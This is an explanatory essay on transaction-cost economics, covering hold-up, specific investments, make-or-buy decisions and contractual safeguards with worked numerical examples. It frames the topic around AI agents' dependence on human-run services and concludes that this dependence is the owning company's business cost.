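# The hold-up problem, vertical integration and AI agents' dependence on human suppliers

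## Why firms make some things and buy others

AI agents are AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems. They depend on people to supply their electricity, make their chips and repair the machines they run on. Firms depend on outsiders too, and some end that dependence by buying the supplier or learning to make the input themselves. To consider whether AI agents would try to do the same, we can start with economists' work, over most of a century, on when a firm gains by supplying itself and when it merely takes over work that someone else does better.

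Economists call the choice between making something and buying it the make-or-buy decision. A café can buy roasted coffee or roast its own beans. If it buys the roastery, it has integrated vertically, which means it has brought a stage of supply under the same ownership as the stage that uses it. An outside roaster serves many cafés, so it can run a larger machine that roasts more cheaply, and a busy week at one café may offset a slow week at another. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), the economist Oliver Williamson concluded on these grounds that buying would normally be cheaper than making if dealing with other firms cost nothing. Economists therefore need to explain why firms make so much themselves.

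### The cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked what determines whether prices or managers' instructions coordinate production. Economics textbooks of the time described prices as directing everything, with workers and machines moving to whichever use earned them more. But inside a firm, a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to.

Coase argued that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and then negotiate a contract for each exchange. Employment reduces the number of contracts, because a worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits, without a new bargain for every task. The further ahead a contract runs, the harder it is to forecast what the buyer will want, so the buyer prefers to agree the outer limits now and settle the details later. Once the buyer directs the supplier's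 resources in this way, the relationship is roughly what Coase meant by a firm. Leaving the details open matters more for labour than for goods, because a buyer can usually state the main features of goods in advance.

A rival explanation, which Coase attributed to the economist Maurice Dobb among others, was that a division of labour would collapse into chaos without someone to coordinate it. Coase replied that prices already coordinate it, so the puzzle is why anyone would replace them.

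Firms save on contracts, but Coase thought that rising costs limit how large they can usefully grow. Managing each additional transaction tends to cost more than managing the last, managers of a large firm make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment, and some inputs may cost a large firm more. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it. New technology can push this boundary either way. The telephone made it cheaper to manage people at a distance, which favours large firms, but it also made it cheaper to deal with other firms. Coase noted that the net effect depends on which cost falls further.

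### Which purchases are risky

Coase had shown that using markets has costs, but not which transactions have high ones. That left the idea open to abuse, because anyone can find some transaction cost to explain anything after the fact. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, a Nobel lecture on four decades of work on Coase's question, accepted this criticism. The remedy was to name in advance the features of a transaction that make markets work badly, then check whether firms integrate where those features are present.

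In the 1979 article, Williamson named three features of a transaction that affect whether a firm makes or buys: how uncertain the future is, how often the transaction recurs, and how far the parties make specific investments. A specific investment is spending that is worth much more with one trading partner than in its next best use. This last feature matters most. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, use the standard screw as their example of a purchase that needs no protection. A buyer who falls out with one screw seller can easily find another, and the seller can easily find another buyer. Uncertainty makes little difference here, because new partners remain easy to find even in an unsettled market. It starts to matter when one side has made a specific investment, because the two sides must then settle every surprise between themselves.

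Specific investments come in several kinds, and four of them will be enough for most purposes.

- **Site.** A glass company builds its bottle plant beside a bottler, to save on transport. *Transaction cost economics and the firm*, a textbook chapter on Williamson's theory, uses this case. Before building, each side could have dealt with many others. Afterwards neither can move its plant, and each has some power over the other.
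- **Physical.** A plastics firm pays for a mould that makes one brand's shampoo bottle. No other brand wants that shape.
- **Human.** A doctoral student spends two years meeting one department's requirements and passing its exams, and can carry only part of that to another university. The same textbook chapter points out how lopsided this is, because the department has invested much less in the student.
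- **Dedicated capacity.** A laundry buys ten more washing machines to take on one large hotel. There is nothing unusual about the machines, but without the hotel the laundry has no work for them. The standard industrial example is the plant that Fisher Body added in 1919 to build car bodies for General Motors.

Tadelis and Williamson add brand names and timing to the list. They also observe that specificity can build up without a deliberate investment, as when two firms' staff learn each other's ways by working together. Such skill is easy to underrate. Williamson repeats a story from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a newly imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. The machine failed for a year to produce a flawless bulb, although an identical one was running successfully in Germany. Williamson's explanation is that the German operators had knowledge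 and manual skill that did not come with the machine.

Specificity is also partly a choice. A buyer can often stay free to change suppliers by redesigning a product around standard parts, with some loss of performance.

### Gaps in contracts

A contract could in principle prevent these problems if it set out what each party would do and pay in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they leave some future situations or aspects of performance unspecified or unprovable in court. A homeowner and a builder might agree a price for a new kitchen without saying who pays if the builder finds a rotten beam behind the wall. They might also agree on "good workmanship", which a judge would struggle to measure. Williamson attributes these gaps to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for the idea that people try to act rationally but can foresee and process only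 so much.

Gaps in a contract would do no harm if people could be relied on to keep their promises. Williamson remarks that the parties would then need only a single clause promising to behave responsibly when something unexpected came up. Gaps become harmful because of opportunism, which Williamson defines as self-interest seeking "with guile". A used-car seller who knows the gearbox is failing, and keeps quiet when the buyer asks about it, is an opportunist. An honest seller may want just as much money for the car but answers the question. Williamson holds that most people do what they say most of the time, and that the problem arises even if only some do not, provided others cannot identify them beforehand.

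Hold-up means using a partner's sunk specific investment to extract better terms than the parties first understood. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, argues that it occurs when an event falls outside the contract and one party can gain more by exploiting it than it would lose in reputation. On this account, hold-up can happen without guile, between people who have never lied to each other. Klein presents his objection to guile as mostly a matter of terminology, but his version is more useful because an outsider can examine what each party stands to gain and lose, whereas guile is hard to observe. His version also covers suppliers that everyone considers decent, which may still raise their prices when a customer has nowhere else to go.

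### Matching purchases to arrangements

Williamson sorted purchases by how often the buyer makes them and how specific the seller's investment is, and paired each type with the arrangement that should handle it most cheaply.

| | Standard | Partly specific | Highly specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occasional** | Standard equipment: ordinary market purchase | Customised equipment: contract with an outside arbiter | A new plant: contract with an outside arbiter |
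| **Recurrent** | Standard material: ordinary market purchase | Customised material: lasting relationship between independent firms | Goods passing between neighbouring plants: vertical integration |

An architect who decides what a building contract requires is an arbiter in this sense. The table assumes a moderate level of uncertainty. If uncertainty were higher, Williamson expected common ownership to replace many of the lasting relationships in the middle column, because the parties would have to renegotiate too often.

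Ownership appears in only one of the six cells, where purchases are both frequent and highly specific. In the other cells, its drawbacks, including a weaker profit motive in the unit the buyer takes over, outweigh its benefits.

Frequency has held up least well of the three dimensions. Peter Klein (2006), in *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics*, finds at least three meanings of the word in the literature, not all of them compatible. In Williamson's table, frequent purchases favour ownership because the firm can spread the cost of a special arrangement over many transactions. But two firms that trade repeatedly also each have a reputation with the other to protect, which makes ownership less necessary. Tadelis and Williamson leave frequency out of their main argument because its implications are ambiguous.

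Tadelis and Williamson use Boeing as an example of integration. For the 787 Dreamliner, the company outsourced more than it ever had. By the last quarter of 2007 its suppliers were struggling, and serious delays followed. Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in the summer of 2009. The problem was that independent firms were slow to adjust to one another, which a common owner can deal with by giving instructions. Tadelis and Williamson do not describe anyone pressing Boeing for a better price. Specific investments can therefore lead to integration even when nobody attempts a hold-up.

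### Monopoly and double markups

Two other reasons for integrating can be mistaken for hold-up. One is ordinary monopoly. A hospital that needs a patented drug faces a high price from the first day, before it has spent anything, because the patent keeps rival makers out. Hold-up can occur without such a barrier. Dozens of glass companies may have competed to build the plant beside the bottler, and the bottler gains its power over the winner only once the plant is built. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) explicitly distinguish between the value a partner can seize from a specialised asset and the extra value an asset has when its owner is protected from new competitors. The remedies also differ. A new bottler on the far side of the country adds competition to the bottling trade but does little for a glass plant already built beside this bottler.

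The other is the double markup, or double marginalization, which arises when two firms in the same supply chain each have market power and each add a margin. For example, suppose a manufacturer makes a product at a cost of 2 per unit, and consumers buy 10 − *p* units at a retail price of *p*.

If one firm both makes and sells the product, its profit at price *p* is (*p* − 2)(10 − *p*). Profit is highest at a price of 6, where the firm sells 4 units and earns 16.

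Suppose the firm is instead split into a manufacturer and a retailer. If the retailer pays a wholesale price *w*, it maximizes its profit by charging (10 + *w*)/2, and so sells (10 − *w*)/2 units. Knowing this, the manufacturer earns the most by setting *w* at 6. The retail price rises to 8 and sales fall to 2 units. The manufacturer's profit is 8 and the retailer's is 4, for a total of 12.

When a supplier and a retailer each add a margin, consumers pay more and the two firms together earn less, because neither firm takes into account the sales the other loses as a result of its margin. A merger removes the second margin, as does a contract under which the retailer pays a fixed fee and then buys each unit at cost. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* traces the idea to an 1838 chapter by Augustin Cournot, although economists now mostly cite an informal treatment by Joseph Spengler from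 1950.

No one in this example has sunk money into a particular partner, and the contract has no gap to exploit. The same would be true of a company that pays a high price for AI chips because few firms can make them. The company has a reason to want its own supply, but the high price is not evidence of hold-up. Hold-up occurs only if the company has spent money that ties it to one supplier and the supplier uses that tie to get better terms.

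### Whose dependence it is

An AI agent depends on human-run services, meaning inputs such as electricity and repair that people provide or keep working. But the theory of the firm cannot simply treat the agent as the buyer, because agents today act for a company or a person who owns the accounts and signs the contracts. If a hosting provider raises its price after a company has built its systems around it, the company pays the difference and decides whether to accept the increase, move elsewhere or build a data centre. In Coase's terms, the agent is inside the firm and works on instructions, much like the workman who changes departments because he is told to.

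Every step of the argument since Coase assumes a party that has invested its own money, gains or loses depending on the terms, and can choose to make what it used to buy. At present, that party is the agent's owner. An agent could take the owner's place only if it controlled resources and made such choices on its own account, or if it pursued aims its owner had not set. Otherwise, the agent's dependence on human-run services is a cost for its owner to manage, who must weigh the same considerations as any other firm.

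## How a sunk investment exposes the investor

A company can compare offers from several hosting providers until it rebuilds its software around one of them. After that, switching would mean rebuilding it again, so the rival offers are worth less to the company than before.

### From many partners to one

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". A buyer first invites bids, and competition among suppliers keeps the price down. The buyer picks one supplier, and one or both sides then make specific investments. The losing bidders can no longer match the winner, because they lack the equipment and experience it has acquired. Eventually the contract runs out, or something happens that it does not cover, and the two sides renegotiate. Each now has only the other to bargain with, so the price can change even if the cost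 of supply has not.

A long relationship does not by itself create this power. An office-cleaning firm may keep the same client for twenty years only because it keeps matching what rivals would charge.

Each side often depends on the other, as the bottler and the glass company did. But Williamson saw some protection in close dealings, because the people who handle the relationship come to trust one another and may refuse to exploit a loophole even when their employer would gain from it.

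### The printing press

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a numerical example of how much a partner can take. A press owner installs a printing press to serve publisher B, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its fixed cost, spread over time, is $4,000 a day, so the owner breaks even at the agreed price. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

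After installation, the owner has three choices:

| Press owner's choice | Daily payment | Running cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print for B at the agreed price | $5,500 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Print for C | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Move the press elsewhere | – | – | $1,000 |

A quasi-rent is what an asset earns, after operating costs, above what it would fetch in another use. Here it is $4,000 minus $1,000, or $3,000 a day. The appropriable quasi-rent is the part that a partner can take because no other user would pay as much. Publisher C's offer protects $1,000 of the $3,000, so B can take the other $2,000.

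Suppose B now pleads that the newspaper business is bad and offers only $4,000. After running costs the owner would have $2,500 left, which is $1,500 less than the press costs. But C's offer would leave only $2,000, so the owner does better to accept. B could push the price down almost to $3,500 before the owner preferred to leave. Without C, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press, and B could push the price almost to $2,500 and take nearly the whole quasi-rent. (Klein and colleagues also mention a floor of $1,500, but that would apply only if the press were worth nothing elsewhere.)

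The press's $4,000 cost does not affect the owner's decision, because the owner has already spent it and cannot recover it by refusing. The owner was only breaking even at $5,500, so the quasi-rent is not excess profit, and B is taking money the owner needs to pay for the press.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper has to come out tomorrow, and B may have no other press available at short notice. The owner might invent a breakdown or claim that maintenance has become unusually expensive, and ask for more than $5,500. B would find either claim hard to disprove in court. Klein and colleagues suggest that this version may be more realistic. How much the owner can get depends on what a missed issue would cost B, which their example does not specify. If B would lose $8,000 in sales and advertising, it would rather pay $7,000 for the day's printing than miss the issue.

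Even a clear contract may not protect B. The owner could still threaten to remove the press illegally. A court might well forbid this, but B would lose issues while waiting for the ruling, so the threat gives the owner leverage.

Klein and colleagues used the losses from delay to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses at the time and book publishers generally did not. Book publishers plan well ahead and can use presses anywhere in the country, so a dispute with one printer does less damage. Magazines fall between the two, and their publishers mostly used outside printers, probably under long-term contracts. The pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that a daily newspaper can keep a press busy every night, whereas a small book publisher would leave its own press idle for much of the year.

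### Why the investor spends too little

When B forces the price down, the press owner loses up to $2,000 a day and B gains the same amount, so the two together are no poorer. The newspaper still comes out. But if people expect such treatment and decide not to invest, both sides lose.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the problem with the dies that stamp body panels for a particular Ford model. The dies are worth little to any other car maker, so an independent owner who had already paid for them would accept a price barely above operating costs. But Ford would face an expensive delay if it had to find another supplier. Klein and colleagues conclude that with separate ownership "neither party would invest in such equipment".

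A partner who takes part of the return makes an investment less attractive, but a smaller investment may still be worth making. To see how much smaller, take a made-up example in which an investment that costs *i* creates a value of 20√*i* when the two partners trade. The value rises with the investment, but each additional unit adds less than the one before.

The best investment for the two partners together maximises the net surplus, which is the value created minus the cost:

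20√*i* − *i*

An additional unit of investment adds 10/√*i* to the value and 1 to the cost. The two are equal when √*i* is 10, so the efficient investment is 100. It creates a value of 200 and a net surplus of 100.

Now suppose that the partners cannot agree a binding price in advance. They bargain after the investment and split the value equally. Suppose also that the investor has no outside option, meaning that it would get nothing if it left the relationship. It receives half the value but pays the whole cost, so it maximises:

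10√*i* − *i*

An additional unit of investment now brings the investor only 5/√*i*, which equals its cost of 1 when √*i* is 5. The investor therefore spends 25 instead of 100. This creates a value of 100, which the two sides split equally, so the investor keeps 25 after subtracting what it spent. Underinvestment reduces the pair's net surplus by 25, to 75.

At an investment of 25, one more unit would add 2 to the value at a cost of 1, so the pair would gain from it. The investor does not spend it, because half of the 2 would go to the partner, leaving the investor only enough to cover the cost. If the two could commit to splitting the net surplus evenly, the investor would choose 100, because that maximizes the net surplus and therefore the investor's half. They cannot rely on such a promise, because the investor has already spent the money by the time they bargain, and the partner has no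 need to share the cost.

The equal split is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Investor's share of the value | Investment | Investor's net gain | Partner's gain | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Three quarters | 56.25 | 56.25 | 37.50 | 93.75 |
| Half | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| One quarter | 6.25 | 6.25 | 37.50 | 43.75 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

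Investment disappears only if the partner takes everything. The partner gets less by taking three quarters of the value than by taking half, because the investor responds by spending so much less. The partner would gain by promising to take only half, but would be tempted to take more once the investment is made.

Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, found both effects in a model in which a firm's shareholders invest and its workers bargain through a union. Without binding contracts, capital in effect costs the firm more than its purchase price, and the gap grows with the union's power. In the example above, an investor who keeps half the value will spend a dollar only if it creates at least two, as if capital cost twice its price. Grout also found that shareholders lose from the absence of binding contracts whatever the union's power, while a weak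 union gains and a union above a certain level of power loses.

Many investments cannot be scaled down gradually, so something like the earlier conclusion about the dies still applies. Suppose that a set of dies costs 120 and creates a value of 200, for a net surplus of 80. An investor who expects to keep half the value would receive 100 and lose 20, so it would not make the dies, even though they are worth making. If the dies cost 90, the investor would make them, and hold-up would only change how the partners divide the gains.

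An outside option helps the investor, but it increases the investment only if its value rises with the investment. Suppose the investor could always leave and earn 20, however much it had spent. If the partners share equally whatever they gain by staying together, the investor receives 10 more than before. It still spends 25, because the return on each additional unit of investment is unchanged. Suppose instead that the investment is worth half as much elsewhere as with the partner. Then the investor receives three quarters of the value and spends 56.25. An investor therefore has a reason to choose equipment that other customers could use.

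### Other costs of preparing for a dispute

Businesses that fear hold-up may also spend money on things they would not otherwise need. Klein and colleagues note that the publisher might pay for standby printing facilities, hold larger inventories or avoid specialised equipment. These precautions have a cost even if nobody carries out a threat and neither side dislikes risk. A publisher might spend $300 a day on a spare press it never uses because having it lowers the printing price by $500 a day. The publisher gains $200, but the printer loses $500, so together they are $300 worse off.

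Bargaining can also be costly. Williamson argued that two partners who depend on each other both want to adapt when circumstances change, but each wants as much of the gain as possible. If a printer finds a way to save $1,000 a week by changing the page size, the two sides may spend months arguing over who gets the savings. The printer may even keep quiet about the idea because it expects the argument to use up the gain.

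Economists disagree about which of these losses matters most. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Oliver Hart contrasts his models with Williamson's account. Hart's models assume that both sides know the facts and renegotiate efficiently, so the entire loss comes from distorted investment. Williamson attributed most of the loss to the bargaining itself. If partners settle every dispute quickly and politely, they seem to have no problem on Williamson's account, but on Hart's they may still be losing a great deal because one of them invested too little years before.

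### Foresight, payments in advance and competition

Even experienced businesses cannot foresee every problem when they sign a contract. Hart gives the example of a power plant that plans to build next to a coal mine. The two can sign a long-term coal contract, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be a problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be very expensive for the plant.

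The plant's owner could not have predicted a problem with ash in particular, but could have predicted that something would go wrong. Hart's theory assumes that the owner does expect trouble, and so might build midway between several mines to avoid depending on one, even though transporting the coal then costs more.

In the numerical example, too, the investor who spends 25 has foreseen everything correctly. A naive investor who expected to keep the full value would spend the efficient 100, receive half of the resulting 200, and have nothing left after costs, while the partner would gain 100. The pair as a whole is better off when the investor is naive, but the investor is not, and it would probably not repeat the mistake.

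Payment in advance is a more promising remedy. A press owner who expects the rent to fall to $3,500 could break even by charging a sum at signing worth $2,000 a day. This may be enough to get a press installed, since anyone can check whether it is there. But it does not ensure that the owner will make the effort to adapt the press to the newspaper's needs if a court cannot judge how well that was done.

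In the numerical example, suppose the partner pays the investor 30 at the start. The investor ends up with 55 and the partner with 20. But the investor keeps the 30 however much it spends, so it still spends 25, and the surplus is still 75.

The payment works if the contract can also require an investment of 100. Each side would then receive 100 of the value, and the investor's share would just cover its costs. Any payment between 25 and 50 would leave both better off than without the agreement. Hart makes the same distinction about the power plant. A contract can specify where the plant stands, and the mine can pay for that in advance, but the contract may not be able to require a boiler well suited to the mine's coal.

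Competition before signing has much the same effect as a payment in advance. If many partners want to deal with one investor, they will bid up to the 50 that each expects to gain later, and the investor could end up with the whole 75. If many investors compete for one partner, they will bid up to 25 each, and the partner could end up with the 75 instead. Either way the investor spends 25, because the bidding is over before it decides how much to invest. Longer contracts and the prospect of future business can do more, because they limit what the partner takes afterwards.

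Competition also helps more if it continues after the investment. *Does competition solve the hold-up problem?* (Felli and Roberts, 2015) models buyers and sellers who invest first and then compete for partners, with the best buyers pairing with the best sellers. Buyers invest efficiently within the constraints of the model. Each seller invests slightly too little, but the total loss may be large. Such competition works only where other partners can use the investment, as publisher C could use the press. It would do little for the owner of the Ford dies, even if there were many other car makers.

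## Contracts, reputation and other protections short of ownership

A supplier that owns dies for only one Ford model can sell the parts they make only to Ford. Ford could solve this by buying the dies itself and lending them to the supplier. The supplier would then have little to lose if Ford left, and Ford could move the dies to another plant if the supplier raised its price.

Coase toured American factories in 1932 as a student on a scholarship. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) quotes letters he wrote to a friend at the time. In March he explained that a firm with specialised machinery and a single customer risks the customer leaving or forcing the price down. The firm's capital therefore costs more, and the customer might save money by making the product itself, even if less efficiently. The businessmen he asked were unimpressed by this argument. By May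 he was reporting that the customer could buy the equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant, and that other contractual devices also dealt with the risk.

Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, objects that a customer who owns every tool in a supplier's plant still does not decide where the supplier builds its next plant. He adds that Ford bought its own tooling for car bodies in the 1920s, apparently without much success. Buying the tools also puts the customer's money at risk, because a supplier might be slow to return them during a dispute.

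### Exclusive contracts

A supplier that has to build a plant for one customer may want a longer commitment. The customer can promise to buy only from that supplier for perhaps ten years, so that it can no longer threaten to buy elsewhere. But the supplier could then raise its price without losing the business, so the contract also has to set a price or a way of calculating one.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston argued in 2000 that exclusivity does not encourage a supplier to make an investment that the customer could not use with another supplier. As with the fixed outside option in the previous section, the supplier receives more money if the customer loses its other offers, but the extra amount does not depend on how much the supplier invests.

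Klein replies that this argument assumes exclusivity penalizes the customer whatever the customer does. In practice, a supplier could not enforce the exclusivity clause while refusing to deliver. It can use the clause only against a customer who threatens to buy elsewhere, so the clause discourages that threat. This reply is most convincing when the contract also sets the price. Otherwise the customer can respect the clause and still bargain over the price.

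### Price formulas and arbitration

A fixed price is simple, but over ten years it can drift far from the supplier's costs. Contracts often use a formula instead:

| Price term | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | Covers the supplier's costs and adds a margin | The supplier earns more by spending more |
| Index | Follows a published price | The index may not track the cost of this product |
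| Most-favoured customer | Charges the buyer no more than others pay for similar goods | Nobody else may buy anything similar |

Suppose a cost-plus contract lets a supplier charge for labour and materials plus 20 per cent, with the margin meant to cover the cost of its plant. A new machine that saved $100 of labour a day would reduce the supplier's margin by $20 a day, and the supplier would also have to pay for the machine, so it has no reason to buy one. The margin can also become too generous. If sales double and the existing plant can handle them, the supplier earns twice as much on the same capital.

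A most-favoured-customer clause gives a buyer little protection when the product is made for that buyer alone, which is when the buyer most needs it. If a mould makes bottles for only one brand of shampoo, there is no other customer's price to compare.

Parties may also agree to send disputes to an arbitrator. Klein and colleagues see arbitration as a way to save on lawsuits and to keep a contract flexible without listing every contingency. Lawsuits can be very slow. Nearly three years after Westinghouse cancelled its uranium supply contracts in the 1970s, the courts had still not decided the cases, and customers who settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. An arbitrator might have been quicker, but would still need some standard to apply. An arbitrator can easily check invoices against a price formula, but has little basis for deciding who should pay for a new plant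 if the contract never mentions one.

### Options to buy or deliver

An option contract gives one party the right, but not the duty, to trade at a set price. A court then only has to check whether that party used its right, not how much anyone invested.

An option contract could solve the hold-up problem. Suppose a supplier's investment of *i* makes its product worth 20√*i* to the buyer, production costs nothing more, and the buyer has an option to purchase at 200. If the supplier invests 100, the product is worth 200 and the buyer is just willing to take it. If the supplier invests less, the buyer refuses. The supplier therefore invests the efficient 100, and a payment at signing can give the buyer a share of the gain.

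This works only if a refusal is final. Suppose the buyer can let the option lapse and then bargain over the product from scratch. With an equal split, the buyer would get 100 of the 200, but it gets nothing if it uses the option. The supplier expects this and goes back to investing 25. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch proved a more general version in 1999. If an investment mainly benefits the other party, and the two cannot rule out renegotiation, they may do no better with a contract than without one.

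The outcome depends on when the option expires. If the price is a little below 200 and the option stays open throughout the talks, the buyer's threat to refuse is weak. The supplier knows that if the talks fail, the buyer will use the option rather than go without the product.

Renegotiation does less harm when an investment benefits the party that makes it. Suppose the supplier's investment lowers its own production costs by 20√*i*, and the contract gives it the option to deliver at a fixed price. The supplier keeps the whole saving, so it invests 100. In 1995, Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed that such an option can lead both sides to invest efficiently even though they may renegotiate later, provided that a court can verify delivery. Their result would be more useful for a supplier deciding whether to buy a faster machine than for one deciding whether to invest in quality that only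 the buyer enjoys.

The economist Rasmusen compares options with requirements contracts, in which a buyer agrees to buy all it needs of a product from one supplier without fixing the amount. Both avoid a problem with contracts that fix the amount and are costly to break, which can force the parties to go through with a trade that has become wasteful. A requirements contract also evens out the seller's profits between good and bad times, which allows a price closer to the cost of producing one more unit.

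### Second sources

A buyer can also keep two suppliers. If one asks for too much, the other can take over part of the work. The buyer has to pay for a second set of tools, and production runs are shorter, which usually raises the cost per unit.

A buyer with a second source is safer because it can easily move its orders, but its suppliers have more reason to fear losing them and so less reason to invest. An exclusive contract has the opposite effects. A contract can try to combine exclusivity with access to other suppliers. Brooks notes in *The holdup game* that General Motors' agreement with Fisher Body allowed GM to seek other suppliers if Fisher could not meet GM's needs.

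### What future business is worth

Most firms rarely go to court over a broken promise. They rely on the fact that a cheat loses future business. Suppose a supplier could make a one-off gain of *G* by exploiting its customer, who would then leave for good. If the relationship continues, the supplier earns *p* more each period than it would elsewhere. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 a period from now. The business that the supplier would lose is worth δ*p* + δ²*p* + δ³*p* and so on, which adds up to δ*p*/(1 − δ). The supplier therefore keeps its word if:

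*G* ≤ δ*p*/(1 − δ)

If *p* is 10 and δ is 0.9, the limit is 90. A supplier that could gain 80 by cheating keeps its word, but it cheats if a surge in demand makes the customer desperate and raises the gain to 120.

The limit also falls if the relationship may end for other reasons. Suppose the relationship survives each period with probability 0.8. A payment next period is then worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, of its face value, and the limit drops from 90 to about 26. To bring the limit back to 90, the customer would have to make the relationship worth 35 a period to the supplier instead of 10.

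Klein and colleagues describe this kind of payment as a premium customers pay for reliability. Rivals cannot easily undercut it, because a supplier who earns no premium has nothing to lose by cheating. Suppliers compete for these customers by spending money they could not recover if they cheated, for example on a sign with the firm's name. The premium then provides only a normal return on that spending.

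Someone who cheats a fellow member of a group can lose the business of other members too. Klein and colleagues suggest that this may be why some people prefer to do business with members of their own church or country club.

### The last period

The formula assumes that neither side knows when the relationship will end. If both know that it will end after ten periods, the supplier has no future business to protect in the tenth and will cheat if it can gain by doing so. The customer expects this, so the promise of business in the tenth period cannot keep the supplier honest in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so in theory the customer cannot trust the supplier even in the first.

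Klein and colleagues offer two solutions. A third party who will still be there at the end, such as an escrow agent, can hold money until both sides have performed. Or a firm can own a brand name that it could sell. Cheating its last customer would lower the price of the name, so even a firm that plans to close has something to lose. The brand name helps only if its future buyers find out about the cheating.

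### Hostages

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson compared some business arrangements to the old practice of exchanging hostages. One party gives the other something it will lose if it breaks its promise. In the example above, the supplier would cheat to gain 120 because its future business is worth only 90. If it also had to forfeit a deposit of 30, it would no longer gain by cheating. A deposit also works in the last period, when there is no future business to lose, but it then has to cover the whole gain.

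If the customer keeps the forfeited deposit, it also covers some of the harm. A supplier who already plans to cheat will be reluctant to offer a deposit, so an offer is some evidence that the supplier intends to keep the agreement.

A customer who holds a supplier's deposit may invent a complaint to keep it. The best hostage is therefore valuable to the party that gives it and nearly worthless to the party that holds it. Alternatively, both sides can give hostages. Williamson thought this helped explain why rival oil companies supply each other with fuel in different regions, since a company that cheats its rival in one region risks its own supply in another.

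Klein and colleagues found a less obvious hostage at Tastee-Freez, an American ice-cream chain. Its franchisees had to buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which they could only rent, for a dollar a month. Without the feeder, the rest of the equipment had little resale value. A franchisee who let quality slip could lose both the franchise and most of what the equipment had cost.

This also left the franchisees exposed, because the company could in principle have terminated all of them at once when the chain stopped growing. Klein and colleagues argue that the value of the company's brand partly deterred it from doing this, and they knew of no evidence that franchisors systematically cheated in this way.

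### The self-enforcing range

In a 1996 paper, Benjamin Klein used the term "self-enforcing range" for the conditions under which both parties do better by keeping their word. Gaps in the contract do little harm within this range, but an unexpected change can push a relationship outside it.

Klein argues that the main purpose of written terms is to help deter hold-ups where reputation alone would be too weak, so they do not need to describe good performance exactly. An exclusivity clause, for example, reduces what a customer can gain by threatening to leave, so the prospect of losing a smaller amount of future business is enough to keep the customer honest. Reputation also has an advantage over the courts, because the two parties usually know whether a promise has been kept, while a judge has to work it out from imperfect contract terms.

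A deal can survive a rise in demand. If the rise permanently doubles both the gain from cheating and the value of future business, the supplier's choice is the same as before. Klein recognises this difficulty and suggests that the gain can grow faster if the supplier's product becomes critical to the customer, because the supplier can then threaten the profits on everything the customer owns. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because after any failed deal one can say that the gain from cheating must have exceeded the value of future business. Predicting a failure would require estimating both amounts beforehand.

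*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements, within or between firms, that depend on the value of the future relationship. For example, a company might promise a bonus for good work that no court could measure. If the company breaks its promise, an independent supplier may be able to sell the product to someone else, but an employee cannot because the company already owns it. The company may therefore be more tempted to break its promise to an employee, while an independent supplier has more power to demand extra money.

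Klein presents ownership as a remedy for a contract that is likely to leave the self-enforcing range. Baker and colleagues argue that ownership changes what each side could gain by cheating, so it can strengthen or weaken an informal agreement. In an essay looking back on this research, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy mention a later working paper on how formal contracts between firms might help informal agreements adapt to events, an idea close to Klein's view of written terms.

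### Whether contracts are usually enough

Coase believed that long-term contracts normally handle specific investments better than ownership does, and that concern for future business usually prevents opportunism. His main example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm that made heavy car frames and shipped them hundreds of miles to Michigan. General Motors was its largest customer, and much of the equipment in its highly automated plant was specific to General Motors cars. When Coase revisited the relationship for lectures in 1987, he found that the two companies had worked together harmoniously for many decades without merging.

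The case shows that large specific investments do not always lead to ownership. Why the companies avoided a fight is less clear. The contracts may have been well designed, or each company may have needed the other too much to risk one. One successful partnership is also little evidence of how often similar ones fail.

Klein agrees that contracts normally work, but argues that a detailed long-term contract becomes dangerous when conditions change, because a court may enforce its wording against the parties' original intent. A customer who has promised to buy from only one supplier cannot leave when the price formula stops making sense. Klein's main example is the contract between General Motors and Fisher Body, although Coase denied that any hold-up took place there.

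Klein also describes Ford's contract with Lear, the sole supplier of seats for the 1996 Taurus. Lear apparently met the original terms, but Ford needed significant changes to get acceptable seats. At one point Lear asked for another $4 million for engineering and $70 more per seat. Ford had no alternative supplier and paid large sums. Some of this money presumably went toward better seats, so it is hard to say how much of the extra payment was due to hold-up.

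Japanese car makers, by contrast, used short contracts that left most things open, according to Klein, and prices came down at regular intervals as sales grew and suppliers' costs fell. Suppliers accepted this because they wanted the next contract. Klein thinks the system worked partly because the car makers expected strong growth, which made future business especially valuable. If he is right, slower growth would weaken the system.

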